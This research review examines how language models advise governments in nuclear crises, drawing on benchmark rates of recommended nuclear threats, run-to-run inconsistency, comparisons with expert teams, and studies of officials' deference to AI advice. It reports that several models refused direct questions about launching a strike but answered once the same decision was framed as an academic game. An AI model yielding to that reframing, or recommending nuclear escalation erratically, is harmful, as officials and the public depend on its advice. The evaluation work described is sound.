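In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58%).

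These rates are far below those in Payne's tournament, where all but one game crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. But each model in his games played many turns against a rival that was also escalating, so the two results don't contradict each other.

A model's answers on escalation also poorly predicted its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The models barely differed on proliferation, and nearly every answer was against acquiring nuclear weapons.

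The models often gave conflicting answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often all five answers to a prompt agreed, and how often the five answers to an escalation prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five agree, escalation | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear, escalation | All five agree, arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% | 86% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% | 48% |
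| Claude | 47% | 17% | 75% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% | 63% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% | 63% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% | 49% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% | 57% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | 65% |

If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two of five runs, an official who asks once has a 40% chance of getting that recommendation and cannot tell from that one answer that the model usually advises something else. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts on which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run.

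The state that the model advised had a large effect on the nuclear share. Averaged across the models, the share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences to the prompt had less effect. When the prompt said that the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

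The benchmark used only English prompts, but language can affect the advice models give. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a fictional nuclear state after nine rounds of a dispute. The history of the dispute stayed the same, and only the language of the prompt changed. According to the benchmark's summary of that experiment, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

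Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the experimenter asked directly about launching a strike. All nine models answered when the experimenter presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A ministry can't count on refusals as a safeguard, because its staff can describe a real crisis as an exercise.

### Why no answer counts as correct

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* does not mark any answer as right or wrong, because even experts can disagree starkly about such cases. Pozniak and Sania give two further reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had chosen differently. Governments also have several goals at once, such as security, legitimacy and political survival at home, and weighing them is partly a political choice.

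The benchmark therefore can't show that GLM is too aggressive or ERNIE too timid. ERNIE's low nuclear share could reflect good judgement or passivity. The gap between North Korea and the United States doesn't prove bias either, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser might give it different advice. The researchers also collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent than the models.

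Inconsistency can count against a model even when no one knows the right answer. If one option is clearly better than the rest, a model that recommends different options in response to the same prompt must be wrong some of the time. If several options are equally good, the official needs to know that, and a single confident recommendation would hide it.

The fixed options are a bigger limitation for judging whether models understand tacit bargaining, because they leave out private signals, conditional offers and requests for more information. The researchers checked how much this mattered by adding "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In the main test, the same models had to choose between cooperating and not cooperating, so some refusals to cooperate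 may hide an offer of conditional restraint.

Narrower questions do have correct answers that a tester can check, such as whether a summary kept a caveat or whether a list of options includes one that does not escalate. Pozniak and Sania propose dividing diplomatic work into tasks of this size and testing each one. They also searched 79,954 research records from 2018 to April 2026 for existing tests and found 12 relevant papers. Seven of these used strategy games such as Diplomacy in place of real statecraft. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may have secret tests of their own.

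### Models compared with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then chose how to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same choices.

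Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With only 48 human teams, though, even a sizeable difference could fail to reach significance. The models failed more clearly in the simulated discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as having a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the actions chosen. If newer models share this weakness, a ministry could not use one to predict how the hardliners in a rival's cabinet would argue.

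The briefing normally included the American president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose "Hold fire unless fired upon". An instruction to avoid escalation may do little if the prompt ranks other goals above it.

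In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including newer ones such as ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students in four simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

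Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models' strategies diverge from people's as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation may be that the models could not respond to what anyone else had done, because the prompt required each model to choose for every country in both rounds in a single answer, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices. The students were also not officials, so disagreeing with them was not necessarily a mistake.

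The models' explanations for their choices mostly cited stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning. But the most common label, applied to about a third of the explanations, combined de-escalation with deterrence and the balance of power. Reasons for calming a crisis could get the same label as reasons for making a threat, so the result is weak evidence that models are conciliatory.

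### How far officials follow AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether military personnel would catch a model's mistakes. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

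In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, which was already right, so the participant had no reason to switch.

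Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained. That is sensible if the tests covered the task. But a ministry that describes its model as "extensively tested" might also make its staff defer to it more on questions the tests didn't cover.

Identifying aircraft is very different from judging a rival's intentions. A cadet can check a wing against a diagram, but officials have no similar way to check whether Belmar is bluffing. They might rely on a model more because they can't check its answer, or less because they trust their own political judgement. The experiment also could not measure mistakes of omission, where a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. For example, an official might never think of a way out of the crisis because the model left it off the list.

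### What each failure would do to advice

A mistake that a model makes in a test would affect a decision only if the model repeated it on a real briefing and officials missed it. The table separates experimental findings from inferences.

| Failure | Shown in experiments | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A bluff taken at face value | Some models from 2023 and 2024 gave in to threats that could not hurt them | Current models would misread a government's bluff |
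| Restraint read as weakness | Models escalated against a restrained GPT-5.2 in Payne's games | They would also misread a state that was ready to retaliate |
| An exit left off the list | No model in Payne's games made a concession | A model that lists options would omit an exit |
| A vague commitment stated as firm | Three models from 2026 often found a definite position in vague party statements | They would do the same with diplomatic texts |

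Suppose Arda is bluffing when its president vows to stay at the reef, and Belmar's model reports the vow as proof of resolve. Belmar gives up its claim even though Arda would have backed down, and Arda learns that such vows work. The opposite mistake could be worse. If Belmar's model dismissed a sincere vow as a bluff, Belmar might start a war that neither side wanted. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate what its rivals would do.

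If the model tells Belmar that Arda keeps its missile boats in port because it lacks the will to use them, Belmar may fire and then have to fight those boats. Payne's results are only partial evidence of this danger, because GPT-5.2's rivals were often right to treat its restraint as passivity.

If a model leaves a face-saving way to withdraw off its list of options, the result can be war even when an official makes the final choice and chooses well from the list. Arda's president would rather leave under cover of a fish survey than fight, but would rather fight than retreat openly. The president will therefore fight if the model omits the survey.

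A summary that turns Calder's vague promise into a firm one could lead Arda to build its fort, as in the earlier example. Officials may not catch the mistake, because they have no reason to check the original when the summary seems clear.

The same mistake could also affect several governments at once. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that use the same vendor may share its failures. If Arda and Calder both ask the same model about Belmar, they may mistake its two answers for independent confirmation.

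### Whether governments should use models at all

The researchers Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl take the strictest position, that governments should not use models in policy without an auditable safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The results above support this demand. A model's advice can change with the run, the language or which state is acting, and one wrong recommendation about nuclear weapons could do harm that outweighs years of saved work.

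This requirement would be stricter for some tasks than for others. A ministry could plausibly show that a model preserves caveats in summaries. It probably could not show today that a model estimates a rival's resolve reliably, because nobody has correct answers to check the estimates against, so the requirement would in effect ban that use.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues for giving models a wider role. He thinks leaders can use them to see more ways a crisis might develop, but should not use them to predict how a war will end or to decide what to do. Nuclear strategy is based on a small number of real crises and war games with human players, and a model can play through hundreds of variations.

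Keay gave a model strategic doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran scenarios that included a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when the state was close to collapse. Most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or further bargaining, and few in decisive victory. He reports that his exercises with people also suggested that losing a regional war is the most likely trigger for nuclear use.

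The model may have repeated assumptions in the material Keay supplied, so hundreds of runs are not all independent evidence. Repetition also can't reveal a path that the model never takes. If it never makes a concession, its map of the crisis will show none. Keay's approach is therefore better for finding possibilities that people have missed than for ruling any out.

Others would use models only to support wargames played by people. In their War on the Rocks article, Panda and Reddie accept that AI tools could help researchers gather data from human players but doubt that the tools should replace those players. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model holds no grudges, does not forget the way people do and may not keep a secret. She argues that professional wargames are more about how people reach decisions than about who wins.

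This is a strong case against using models to imitate officials, but a weaker one against using them as advisers, since an adviser with no grudges and a better memory might be an improvement. The worry about secrets applies to both uses. A middle option is to have a model play the opponent while people make their own side's decisions. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluated an AI opponent of this kind in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

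Human advisers fail too, which is a good objection to this caution. Germany's secretary of state dismissed Russia's sincere warning in July 1914, and several of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike on Cuba. People can also be wrong to ignore a machine. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

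A model therefore only has to improve on the advice a government would otherwise get, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The comparisons with people measure how often models and humans made the same choice, not which of them chose better. Human advisers also tend to make different mistakes from one another, so one of five advisers may raise an objection that the other four missed, which is less likely with five copies of one model.

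### Checks before relying on the advice

The simplest check is to ask the model more than once. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating each prompt, shuffling the options, varying the acting state and the framing, and checking whether the list leaves out answers that a model would give. Five runs may not be enough to reveal rare but dangerous advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that the recommendation won't appear in five runs and a 12% chance that it won't appear in twenty. Officials should see how often the model gave each recommendation, not just which one was most common.

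Staff should also change the names of the countries and the language of the prompt. If the advice changes, they should check whether a fact, such as a difference in nuclear doctrine, justifies the change.

The ministry should keep the exact words of every threat, promise and condition next to the model's summary. Someone who knows the original language should note any wording that could be read another way. Pozniak and Sania say testers should score, among other qualities, how well a model preserves caveats and handles ambiguity.

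Officials should write their own list of options before they see the model's, so that they don't overlook an option because the model left it out. They can then ask the model separately how each side could back down without humiliation. They should also ask for options twice, once with an instruction to prevail and once with an instruction to settle, because stated goals had a strong effect in the simulated crises and negotiations. They should look more closely at any option that appears under only one instruction.

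A separate experiment is needed to test whether officials notice what a model leaves out. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, describes experimental wargames that researchers can run dozens or even hundreds more times than traditional ones. In such a game, researchers could give the reef dispute to three groups of officials. One would work without a model, one would receive a model's full list of options, and one would receive the same list without the fish survey. If the third group proposed a survey or something similar less often than the group without a model, the incomplete list would have made the officials' thinking worse.

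A ministry should repeat these checks whenever the vendor updates the model. It should also record the version, the full prompt and every run. Otherwise, after a bad decision, nobody could tell whether the model usually gave that advice or an official had picked the one run in twenty that did.
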